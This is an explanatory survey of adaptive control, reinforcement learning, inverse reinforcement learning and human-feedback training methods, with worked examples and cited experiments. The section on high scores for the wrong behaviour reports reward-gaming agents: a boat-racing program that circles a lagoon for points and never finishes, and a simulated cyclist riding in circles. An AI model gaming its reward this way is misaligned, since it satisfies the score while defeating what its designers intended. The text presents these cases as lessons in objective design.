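By the end of the 1970s, researchers had stability proofs for several families of adaptive controllers. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the structure of the machine's equations and lacked only the parameter values. Real machines also have fast dynamics that designers leave out, such as bending metal and motor lag. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) tested how adaptive controllers behaved when these dynamics were present.

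Rohrs and colleagues simulated a machine with a main response time of about one second and a much faster response that the controller's design ignored. The command was constant, and a small sine wave disturbed the measured output. For a long time the machine seemed to have settled, with only a steady ripple in its output, but one of the controller's gains kept drifting until the whole system became unstable. A constant disturbance eventually had the same effect. They concluded that the existing algorithms could not be used with confidence in practice.

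The one-gain example shows how a drift like this can arise. Suppose the command is zero and the sensor reads x plus noise. The reference model stays at zero, so e and x are the same noisy reading, and the update rule squares that reading. The square is never negative, so the gain can only rise, and positive and negative noise do not cancel out.

In the idealised machine, a drifting gain would do no harm because any gain above 2 is stable. But if the controller's action takes effect after a delay of 0.1 seconds, the gain must also stay below about 14. A drifting gain will eventually pass that limit, with no warning sign in the tracking error. Reducing the noise only postpones the failure. In the analysis by Rohrs and colleagues, the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving the disturbance quadruples that time.

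Several repairs followed, each requiring knowledge that the original method did not need. With a dead zone, the controller stops learning whenever the error is small enough to be noise, so the designer must know how large the noise can be. With projection, the controller keeps the gain inside a preset range. If the engineer in the example knows that a is at most 5, the gain never needs to exceed 6, and a ceiling of 10 would stop the drift well before 14. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use projection in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear machines whose whole state can be measured.

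Leakage, or σ-modification, continually pulls the gain back towards zero by subtracting σk̂ from the update. This prevents unlimited drift but also gradually erases what the controller has learned. With a = 2, γ = 1, σ = 0.08 and no noise, the example no longer settles at zero. As x shrinks, the gain leaks away until it can barely hold the machine, and x comes to rest at 0.4 or −0.4. If a were 8, this permanent error would be 0.8. The designer can't predict the error without knowing a, but the controller was supposed to work without that knowledge. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) proves a general result of this kind and presents a design that avoids the problem by combining a dead zone with an update that slows down as the gain grows.

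Flight tests of later designs gave mixed results. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes how NASA and Boeing flew controllers with neural networks on a modified F-15B between 1999 and 2009. In the flights of 2006 to 2008, networks that kept learning in the air improved pitch control in tests of structural damage. In tests of faulty control surfaces, the outcome ranged from a slight improvement to occasional rolling oscillations involving the pilot. The engineers then added dead zones and a form of leakage, and results improved. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive controller for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15's MH-96 controller.

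### Searching for the best operating point

A reference model is useful only if the designer knows what response to ask for. Sometimes nobody knows the right setpoint, but the designer can measure a quantity that should be as large as possible. For example, an engineer may want a pump to run at its most efficient speed without having a formula that relates speed to efficiency.

Extremum seeking finds such a point by wobbling the setting slightly and watching the output. Suppose the output is 10 − (s − 3)², where s is the setting, but the controller does not have this formula. At s = 1, moving up to 1.1 raises the output from 6 to 6.39, and moving down to 0.9 lowers it to 5.59. The output rises and falls with the setting, so the controller increases s. At s = 5, the output falls when the setting rises, so the controller decreases s. At s = 3, a wobble of 0.1 in either direction gives 9.99,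 and the search stops. The controller finds the direction by multiplying the output by the wobble and averaging the result, which gives an estimate of the slope.

Oliveira (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Control*, traces extremum seeking to a 1922 scheme by the French engineer Maurice Leblanc for electric railways. The method had no rigorous stability theory until 2000, when Miroslav Krstic and Hsin-Hsiung Wang showed that a system can converge to a small neighbourhood of the optimum. Their proof requires the search to be slow compared with the machine's own dynamics, because otherwise the controller would respond to transients as if they were the effect of a new setting. The search also reaches only the nearest local optimum, and it needs a single measurable quantity to optimize, which a goal like the comfort of a leg brace's wearer does not provide.

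### Learning from a programmed reward

Many tasks have no reference response to copy and no single setting to tune. To run, a robot needs a long, coordinated series of joint movements, and its designer may not know which series is best. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function, and the robot learns the movements by trial and error.

For the best possible policy, the Bellman equation for the value V of a situation s includes a choice of action:

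V(s) = the largest, over all actions, of [reward + γ × V(next situation)]

Here γ is again the discount factor. Suppose a legged robot can shuffle, which gives a reward of 1 at every step and keeps it upright, or lunge, which gives a reward of 3 once but leaves it on the ground with no further reward. With γ = 0.9, shuffling for ever is worth 10, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and lunging is worth 3. With γ = 0.5, shuffling is worth 2, so the best policy is to lunge.

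A program could solve this equation exactly by listing every situation, but only for small problems. A robot with six joints has at least six angles and six speeds. Dividing each of these into just ten levels gives a million million situations. Programs therefore use neural networks to approximate the solution. In actor-critic methods, one network, the actor, is the policy, and another, the critic, predicts the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. The version that Vernade and colleagues describe repeats four steps:

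1. The actor outputs an average and a spread for each joint's torque, and the program draws the actual torques at random from that range. The randomness lets it try out new movements.
2. The simulator returns a reward and the next situation. The program stores this experience in a memory of the most recent 100,000 steps.
3. The program draws 256 stored experiences and uses them to correct the critic. Suppose the critic predicted 10 for an action that earned a reward of 2 and led to a situation where it predicts 11. With γ = 0.9, the prediction should have been closer to 2 + 0.9 × 11 = 11.9, so the program raises it part of the way.
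4. The program adjusts the actor so that actions the critic rates above average for their situation become more likely, and those it rates below average become less likely.

The critic's errors play much the same role as the tracking error in adaptive control, but there is no Lyapunov function to guarantee stability. The critic learns partly from its own predictions, and with neural networks these updates can diverge. Common algorithms limit the problem with practical tricks, such as training two critics to avoid overestimates. Vernade and colleagues warn that the methods must still be used with caution and are less mature than those of control engineering. The robot may also fall many times during training, because the method is designed to produce a good final policy and does not guarantee performance before then. These falls matter little in a simulator, which can restart after each one.

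### A runner whose joints change

A policy trained in this way is usually fixed once training ends, so it has the weakness that adaptive control was designed to correct. In their August 2026 tutorial, Vernade and colleagues combined the two methods on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints that researchers often use to compare algorithms. It receives a reward for running but no demonstrations of how to run.

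An actor-critic algorithm learned to run in about 200,000 steps, after which its performance levelled off. Vernade and colleagues trained it for a million steps, froze the policy and tested it for another 200,000. They then halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might. Performance dropped drastically because the policy was still applying torques suited to the original damping.

The right sequence of joint angles had hardly changed, however, so in the combined design the learned policy sets target joint angles in an outer loop, and an inner loop converts them into torques. An inner loop with fixed gains helped only slightly after the change. When model-reference adaptive control adjusted the inner loop, the joints behaved much as they had before the change, and the runner recovered.

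A simplified equation for one joint shows why this can work. The joint's natural damping and one of the controller's gains both multiply the joint's speed, so they add up to a single coefficient. If lubrication halves the damping, the controller can compensate by raising that gain. The dynamics then remain almost the same as in training, so the outer policy doesn't need retraining.

The experiment suited the method well because the change affected only damping, and the adaptive controller adjusted only the gain that compensates for damping. Even so, Vernade and colleagues had to use a tiny adaptation rate and restrict the gain's range, because the linear reference model can't represent how the runner's feet hit the ground. They also replaced the tracking error with the one-step prediction error, which gave up the theoretical guarantee. They did not compare the design with continued training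 of the policy, so the result shows that the two methods can complement each other, but not that combining them is the best response to a change. A broken leg would probably require a different gait, which restoring the old joint dynamics would not provide.

### Walking robots and racing drones

Physical robots have also learned from programmed rewards. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe, 2025) lists walking and running policies for the four-legged MIT Cheetah and ANYmal and the two-legged Cassie. Most algorithms need millions of steps, which would wear out a real robot, so engineers train in simulation and randomly vary properties such as friction and mass. A policy that works across these variations is more likely to work on the real robot. Robust control also designs for a range of models, but it includes a proof that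 the controller works across that range, which this training does not provide.

A reward function for walking needs many terms. A widely used one that Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in 2021 for the ANYmal robot rewards it for matching a commanded forward speed and turning speed, and for keeping each foot in the air long enough to take proper steps. It subtracts points for bouncing, tilting, large torques, fast joint movements, abrupt changes in joint commands and knocking its legs against things. The score for speed falls smoothly as the error grows, so a robot that misses the commanded speed by 0.5 m/s gets about 37 per cent of the full amount. With thousands of simulated robots practising at once, training for flat ground took less than four minutes. Choosing the terms and their weights took human judgment, as it did for the comfortable car.

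Drone racing has a clearer goal. Swift, a University of Zurich drone that Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described in 2023, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its reward had terms for progress towards the next gate, keeping that gate in the camera's view and smooth commands, with a penalty for crashing. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. Its neural network, also trained by reinforcement learning, sent commands directly to the motors.

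Swift's reward contained no term for winning. Progress worked as a substitute because the drone could collect more of it only by getting round the course faster. If it flew back and forth in front of a gate, it would lose on the way back what it had gained on the way there. Racing also takes place on a known track with few ways to fail, which makes it much easier to score than navigation on a crowded pavement.

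### High scores for the wrong behaviour

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program whose reward was a poor substitute for its intended goal. They trained it to play the video game CoastRunners, in which players are meant to finish a boat race ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and they used the score as the reward. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, hitting each one as it came back. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others, went the wrong way round the course and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

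The learning algorithm had worked properly, and a better one would have found the lagoon sooner. The fault lay in the objective, as with Wiener's bottle factory. Programs can also exploit a reward model learned from people, but here the flaw was in a formula that anyone could have read beforehand. Nobody had worked out which behaviour would score highest under it.

Designers often respond by adding rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping. This can create new loopholes. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with a bonus for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it, and the cyclist learned to ride in circles. The following year, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave a formula that avoids such loops. The designer assigns each situation a number Φ, such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds to each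 reward

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

When the program adds up the discounted rewards, the Φ terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(starting situation). This amount is the same for every policy, so the bonus can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. For the same reason, the bonus can't repair a bad reward. If circling in the lagoon earns the highest score, it will still do so after the designer adds a shaping bonus of this kind for approaching the finish line.

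The designer can also impose constraints that forbid collisions or limit how often they may happen, instead of deciding how many points to deduct for each one. Constraints suit requirements that nobody wants to trade away, such as the maximum torque on a wearer's knee. But they help only with faults that the designer has foreseen and can measure, so a boat that may not collide can still circle in the lagoon. During ordinary actor-critic training, the system may also break a limit before it learns to stay within it. Vernade and colleagues point to a growing body of work on algorithms that guarantee constraints are met during learning as well.

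The simplest reward for the boat would be 1 for finishing the race and 0 for everything else, so circling would earn nothing. But an untrained policy that never finishes also earns nothing, so its rewards don't distinguish good attempts from bad ones. If a task takes 20 correct choices in a row and a random policy gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. Ter and colleagues list ways around this, including a curriculum of easier tasks and breaking a long task into shorter ones, but the designer must then choose the easier tasks or the parts.

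A success label also leaves out how the robot completed the task. If a camera checks only whether a mug of coffee is on the table, the robot gets a label of 1 whether it carries the mug upright or spills half the coffee on the way. The designer can add a reward term for spilling, another for speed near people's faces, and so on. Someone who guides the robot's arm through the task once gives it a way to reach its first success and an example of how to hold the mug.

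## Inferring the objective from demonstrations

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find every cost function for which a given controller is optimal. He solved it for linear dynamics with a quadratic cost and a single control input. The problem becomes useful for robots when the controller is a person. A demonstration is a recording of a person performing the task, often by driving the robot remotely, and it contains the person's actions but not the reasons for them. If a robot could infer the person's objective from those actions, nobody would have to write it down.

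### Working backwards from a controller

In the one-number regulator example, the next state was s + a, the cost at each step was s² + r × a², and the best action was a = −s × P/(r + P), where P² = P + r. Now suppose that r is unknown, but an observer sees someone correct a fixed share K of the deviation at every step, so that a = −Ks. Since r + P equals P², K must be P/P², or 1/P. Therefore P = 1/K, and

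r = P² − P = 1/K² − 1/K

Someone who removes half the deviation each time acts as if r were 2, and someone who removes a quarter acts as if r were 12.

Some controllers aren't optimal for any sensible cost of this form. With K = 1.5, the state overshoots the target at every step, and the formula gives r ≈ −0.22, which would reward the controller for effort. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if the cost may also include the product of state and action, every linear controller that responds only to the current state is optimal for some cost. For K = 1.5, one such cost is (a + 1.5s)², which answers Kalman's question but gives no information about the goal, because it is zero whenever the controller follows its existing rule, a = −1.5s.

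Even in the well-behaved cases, the observer can recover only the ratio of the weights. Multiplying the whole cost by ten gives 10s² + 20a², and the best action is still −s/2. The estimate of r is also sensitive to small errors in measuring K. If the person's true K is 0.5 but the observer measures 0.45, the inferred r is 2.7 instead of 2.

Knowing r helps when the machine changes. If a new motor made every action three times as strong, a robot that had copied the rule a = −s/2 would overshoot, as in the earlier table. A robot that had inferred r = 2 could solve the regulator problem again for the new motor and find that the best action is about −0.28s, which removes 84 per cent of the deviation without overshooting.

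### Many rewards for one policy

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought this problem into reinforcement learning with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. In the simplest version, there is a finite list of situations, each with its own reward, and the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the condition that the rewards R must satisfy for that policy to be optimal:

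(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

P₁ contains the probabilities of moving between situations under the demonstrated action, and Pₐ contains those under the alternative. I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value function of the demonstrated policy. The condition therefore requires the demonstrated action to lead, on average, to situations at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

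A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, and so do many other rewards. For example, the legged robot described earlier could shuffle forever or lunge once and fall. If each step of shuffling earns a reward of x and a lunge earns y, then with γ = 0.9, shuffling forever is worth 10x. An observer who sees the robot shuffle learns only that y is at most 10x.

Ng and Russell chose the candidate reward that most clearly separates the demonstrated action from the next best one, with a cap on the size of rewards and a penalty that favours small ones. With a cap of 1, maximising 10x − y gives x = 1 and y = −1, or y = 0 if the penalty is moderate. Either answer rules out the useless all-zero reward, but both are wrong, because a lunge in the original example earned three times as much as a step of shuffling. The mistake has no effect until the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.5,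 a robot with the true reward would lunge, while one with the inferred reward would keep shuffling.

A second demonstration at γ = 0.5 would have exposed the error. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved more generally that, for policies with some randomness, demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can identify the underlying reward. Since we can't adjust a person's discount factor, the practical option is to have them demonstrate the same task in different environments, such as several kitchens.

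### Matching the demonstrator without knowing the weights

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to perform well without identifying the reward. They assumed that it is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right-hand lane or having just hit another car:

reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Each φ is a feature, scaled between 0 and 1, and each w is an unknown weight. For any policy, let μ be the list of discounted feature totals that it collects on average. The value of the policy is then w · μ, the sum of each weight times its total. If the robot's totals differ from the demonstrator's by at most ε, then

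|w · μ(robot) − w · μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ε

for every set of weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. The robot therefore does about as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard, whatever that standard is.

To find such a policy, the program repeats three steps:

1. It looks for the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin, and stops if that margin is below ε.
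2. It uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
3. It adds this policy to the collection and returns to the first step.

The designer can then pick one policy from the collection or have the robot choose one at random before each run, with probabilities set so that its average totals match the demonstrator's.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a simulated motorway where their car drove faster than all the others. One of the two researchers drove in five styles, some deliberately dangerous, for two minutes each. The table shows four of these styles.

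| Demonstrated style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.08 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.23 |
| Drive off the road on the right, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.11 |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.01 |

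The last two drivers spent the same share of the time in collisions, although one aimed for them and the other was indifferent. The inferred weights reflect this difference because the indifferent driver's collisions result from staying in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng caution that their theory guarantees the behaviour but not the weights, so the match between the weights and the drivers' aims may be partly luck.

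The guarantee also covers only what the features can express. Abbeel and Ng show that the shortfall is at most proportional to the part of the true reward that the features leave out.

### Choosing among the matches

Usually many policies match the same totals. If a demonstrator spends half the time in each of two lanes, a robot could change lanes halfway through every trip, or it could keep to one lane for the whole trip and choose that lane by tossing a coin. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this ambiguity by choosing the probabilities that match the totals but are otherwise as evenly spread as possible. When actions have predictable results, this gives each path the probability

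P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z

where f(path) is the list of feature totals along the path and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and a path whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. To fit the weights, the program raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrators collect more of than the model predicts, and lowers it in the opposite case, until the totals match.

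This model allows for mistakes, since a worse path is less likely but still possible. The overall scale of the weights, which Kalman's problem left undetermined, now measures how consistently people choose the better option. For example, multiplying the weights by ten would make the better of those two paths about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the model to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose satellite positioning data covered more than 100,000 miles. The features included each road segment's type, speed and number of lanes, and the kind of turn at each junction. The model was given the start and end of 7,403 trips that it had not trained on, and its most likely route overlapped with the driver's for 79 per cent of the distance on average. Predicting the fastest route gave 72 per cent, and the best competing method gave 78 per cent. The learned weights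 thus reflect some driver preferences beyond travel time, but most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning a cost function, and little from the maximum-entropy formula.

### The Stanford helicopter

The best-known robot to learn from demonstrations in this period was a radio-controlled helicopter at Stanford. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used a pilot's flights to help find a dynamics model and a reward, and the helicopter flew four manoeuvres, including a flip and a roll. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes the system that went on to fly complete airshows.

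They had previously specified the target trajectories by hand, which gave flips and rolls of novice quality and failed repeatedly on the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground. An engineer writing such a trajectory has to know the helicopter's position, angle and speed at every moment, and the helicopter must be physically able to follow them.

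For the later system, the researchers first fitted a rough model of the dynamics to 20 minutes of ordinary flight data. An expert pilot then flew each manoeuvre or airshow about ten times, and the researchers kept roughly the best five. Even in these, the pilot drifted, flew some parts faster than others and made different mistakes each time. Averaging the recordings moment by moment would have mixed the top of one loop with the side of another, and the result might have been impossible to fly.

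Abbeel and colleagues instead treated each recording as a noisy, unevenly timed observation of a single trajectory the pilot intended. Their program stretched and compressed the recordings in time until they lined up with its current estimate of that trajectory, then re-estimated the trajectory from the aligned recordings and the dynamics model, and repeated both steps. The researchers could also add the kind of advice a flying instructor gives, such as keeping a flip in one place.

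Lining up the recordings also improved the dynamics model. The rough model left out the air that the helicopter stirs up, and in violent manoeuvres its predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by as much as three times the acceleration due to gravity. The errors were similar at the same point in every flight, so the program fitted a separate correction for each moment of the manoeuvre, using data from within a second or two of it.

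A conventional optimal controller, a version of the linear-quadratic regulator for non-linear dynamics, then flew the helicopter. It replanned the next two seconds 20 times a second, added a penalty based on the plan's final state, and included integral terms to counter steady wind. The researchers chose the penalty for straying from the target trajectory themselves, and found that a wide range of weights worked. The helicopter therefore learned a moving setpoint from the pilot, but not how the pilot would trade a metre of height against a few degrees of tilt.

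The helicopter flew the tic-toc on its first attempt. During rolls, its position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres under the earlier method. On its first run through one airshow, it was off the target by an average of 3.29 metres, and adding its own flight data to the dynamics model reduced this to 1.75 metres. It also landed 25 times with the engine off without damaging anything. The pilot agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

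The program could fly better than the pilot who taught it because his errors varied from flight to flight and partly cancelled out. If he had tilted too far at the top of every loop, the program would have treated the excess tilt as intended.

### Copying the actions instead

DeviceGuru's *Robotic helicopters teach themselves stunts* reports that the Stanford team ruled out simply replaying the pilot's joystick movements, because gusts of wind make every flight different. A less crude form of copying does respond to the situation. In behaviour cloning, a program collects pairs of situations and actions from the demonstrations and trains a policy π to reproduce them, for instance by minimising

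the sum of (π(situation) − the person's action)² over all recorded pairs

Behavioral cloning requires no reward, no model of the dynamics and no trial and error. Its early successes include ALVINN, a 1989 neural network that steered a van by camera, and a 1992 program that learned to fly in a simulator, according to lecture slides from McGill University (2024).

Behavioral cloning ignores the consequences of actions. Suppose half the demonstrators steer left around a tree and half steer right. The policy with the smallest squared error averages the two and drives into the tree. Newer policies avoid this by learning the distribution of demonstrated actions and sampling from it.

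A harder problem is that small errors compound. A cloned policy that points a car one degree off course at 20 m/s drifts 35 centimetres sideways every second. A good driver rarely lets the car drift far from the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to return. Because the policy is in a situation unlike its training data, its next action is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further.

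Mistakes can compound quickly. Suppose a policy has a 0.1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step in familiar situations, and that after its first mistake every later action is wrong. Over 100 steps, it takes 4.9 wrong actions on average, compared with 0.1 if it could recover at once. Over 200 steps, it takes 18.8, almost four times as many in a task twice as long. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that in the worst case the harm grows with the square of the task's length.

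The worst case does not always happen. If a robot copies the regulator's action as −0.45s instead of −0.5s, a deviation of 8 still shrinks to 4.4, then 2.4, then 1.3, because the copied rule applies in every state and pushes back towards the target. A neural network trained only on driving in the middle of the lane is not guaranteed to steer back from the edge. Dean Pomerleau, who built ALVINN, later added artificially shifted camera images to the training data and paired each with the steering that would bring the van back. In DAgger, a method from 2011, a person gives the correct action for situations that the robot's own policy gets into.

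Inferring a reward avoids much of this problem, because the robot can plan a way back from situations nobody demonstrated. In another of Abbeel and Ng's simulations, a program had to cross a grid in which 30 per cent of moves did not go as intended. Inverse reinforcement learning came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, while a program that repeated the expert's past actions, and moved at random in unfamiliar squares, needed far more. But inverse reinforcement learning had an exact model of the grid to plan with, and robots in people's kitchens have no comparable model.

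### Robots trained on thousands of hours

That is one reason behaviour cloning became the usual starting point for general-purpose robots. Many of these use vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence described one such model, π0.5. Its training data included about 400 hours of demonstrations by mobile robots in around 100 homes, along with recordings from other robots and pictures and text from the web. A robot running the model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. In November 2025, Generalist AI reported training a model on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation.

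More varied data makes the unfamiliar situations that cause compounding error rarer, but does not eliminate them. Long tasks remain difficult even for a reliable policy. If a robot completes each stage 98 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a failure, it will finish a 20-stage task only 67 per cent of the time.

Many models of this kind also predict about a second of movement at a time. The robot then makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to make an error, but it responds later if a plate slips during that movement.

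This kind of pretraining gives the robot no explicit objective. An instruction such as "put the plates in the sink" selects which demonstrations the robot's movements should resemble. The network does not separately score where the plates end up, so it has no basis for choosing a better method that nobody demonstrated.

Some systems combine copying with a reward. In January 2026 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher over about four minutes. The fast inner loop that keeps the robot balanced was trained with reinforcement learning in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. As with the Stanford helicopter, people supplied the movement to follow and engineers decided how to score deviations from it.

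### When the demonstration is the problem

All these methods need someone who can perform the task. A person with a weak leg, for example, cannot show a motorised brace how to support a normal stride. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the need for good demonstrations and the difficulty of outperforming the demonstrator among the main limits of inverse reinforcement learning.

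Cloning ties a robot's performance most closely to that of its teachers. If the teachers drop one mug in ten and the recordings include those attempts, a faithful copy will also drop about one in ten. Engineers can discard the failures, as the Stanford team discarded the weaker flights, but they need a way to judge which attempts were good. A robot that infers a reward has more room to improve, because it may find a better way to earn that reward than its teachers did.

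However, it may infer the wrong reward if the person could not do what they wanted. Suppose someone wants to remove the whole deviation at each step, so their true r is zero, but a stiff joystick lets them remove only half. The formula gives r = 2, which wrongly implies that they dislike effort. More demonstrations with the same joystick would give the same answer. An observer who knew about the joystick could correct for it, but would then have to model the person's abilities as well as their goals.

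People may also not want what they demonstrate. In a 2017 driving-simulator study, Chandrayee Basu and colleagues found that people tended to prefer an autonomous car that drove more defensively than they did, though many chose the style they believed was their own. For the comfortable car, even a perfect inference from a commuter's driving could give the wrong weight on jerk. The commuter could correct it by riding in the car and judging the result, which takes no driving skill. As The Gradient points out, people can easily tell whether a simulated figure is running properly, though they could hardly specify the joint movements that would make it run.

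## Human scores and comparisons as a training signal

A passenger who can't drive can still press one button when the ride is good and another when it is bad. The passenger reacts late, so the computer has to work out which moment each press refers to. It also needs an assumption about whether the passenger's standard is fixed or depends on how the car has been driving so far.

### Predicting the trainer's approval

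*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watches a program act and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program uses these key presses to learn a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much approval action a will get in situation s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

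TAMER chooses each action using only the approval it predicts for that action, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences. Someone teaching the puzzle game Tetris, for example, disapproves of a badly placed piece at once, rather than waiting until the game is lost. The program therefore doesn't have to work out which of several hundred earlier moves caused the loss. It also has no incentive to keep repeating a praised step to collect more praise, as a program that added up approval might.

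The program doesn't need to try actions at random. If the trainer keeps disapproving of one action, the approval the program predicts for it eventually drops below that of another action, and the program tries that one instead. When the trainer presses nothing, the program doesn't change its predictions, because the trainer may be satisfied, distracted or gone.

In Tetris the program placed less than one piece per second, so a press clearly referred to the latest piece. Knox and Stone also used Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. Here the program acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can respond. Knox and Stone assumed that each press referred to something between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. An action's share of the credit is the probability that the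 press was meant for it. If the press comes just as an action ends, the shares are as follows.

| When the action took place | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the press | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds before | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds before | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds before | 37.5% |

The program averages its predictions for these actions, weighting each by its action's share, and compares the result with the press. It then corrects its predictions to reduce the difference.

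Nine people used TAMER to train Tetris programs, which cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. A genetic algorithm that learned without a trainer eventually cleared 586,103 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned nothing in the first 500. In Mountain Car, 19 people used TAMER to train programs that did better over the first five attempts than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm tuned for performance over 20 attempts. After that, the two were about equal. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen. TAMER thus helped programs learn quickly at first, but the trainers' judgment limited how well the programs could eventually perform. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program further.

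Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended the method to a neural network that learned from screen images of the Atari game Bowling. For each pairing of a press with a recent action, the network reduces

loss = w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where h is the trainer's score and w is the probability that the score refers to that action. Warnell and colleagues allowed for delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds. They had already trained the image-processing layers on pictures of the game, so the trainer's feedback was needed only to teach which actions were good. After 15 minutes of feedback, the program often outscored the person who had trained it. Deep reinforcement learning systems that trained on the game's own score for days had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270.

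### Approval relative to current behaviour

TAMER assumes that the same action in the same situation always receives the same approval. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones, and the workers rated each step from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, some workers had a "bad" dog that walked straight across the green tiles, some had an "alright" dog that took a long detour, and some had a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The first step of the detour received an average rating of +9.8 from workers who had started with the bad dog, −18.3 from those with the alright dog, and −10.8 from those with the good dog.

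The workers were therefore judging the step partly by what the dog had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total future reward expected after taking action a in situation s, and V is the total expected if the dog behaves as it usually does. If the bad, alright and good routes are worth 2, 6 and 9, the detour has an advantage of 6 − 2 = +4 for a dog that always crosses the green tiles, and 6 − 9 = −3 for a dog that always takes the best route.

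These signs match the workers' ratings. However, the advantage is zero for a dog that always takes the detour, and workers gave such a dog clearly negative ratings. They may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve, which the advantage doesn't capture.

MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It works like the actor-critic methods described earlier, but replaces the critic's estimate with the person's feedback f:

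change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, α sets the size of the change, and the last term is the direction to change θ to make action *a* more likely. Praise makes the action more likely, and disapproval makes it less likely. A trainer can therefore praise a mediocre action while the robot is still doing worse, and discourage it once the robot can do better. Animal trainers use the same strategy.

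If f equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a later variant under the same condition. The proofs describe an idealised trainer, because real trainers can only estimate the policy by watching the robot, and the dog experiment suggests that their feedback isn't exactly the advantage.

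One of the researchers used COACH to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, five behaviours, such as following a ball or travelling back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. Each took less than two minutes to teach. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. When the trainer pressed a button to give feedback, the program applied it to the action taken 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. For an ordinary press, the weight fell to about 21 per cent for actions one second older, but for a special "+4" press, it was still 83 per cent for actions a minute older. The trainer could therefore use the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then reward the whole trip with one "+4" press.

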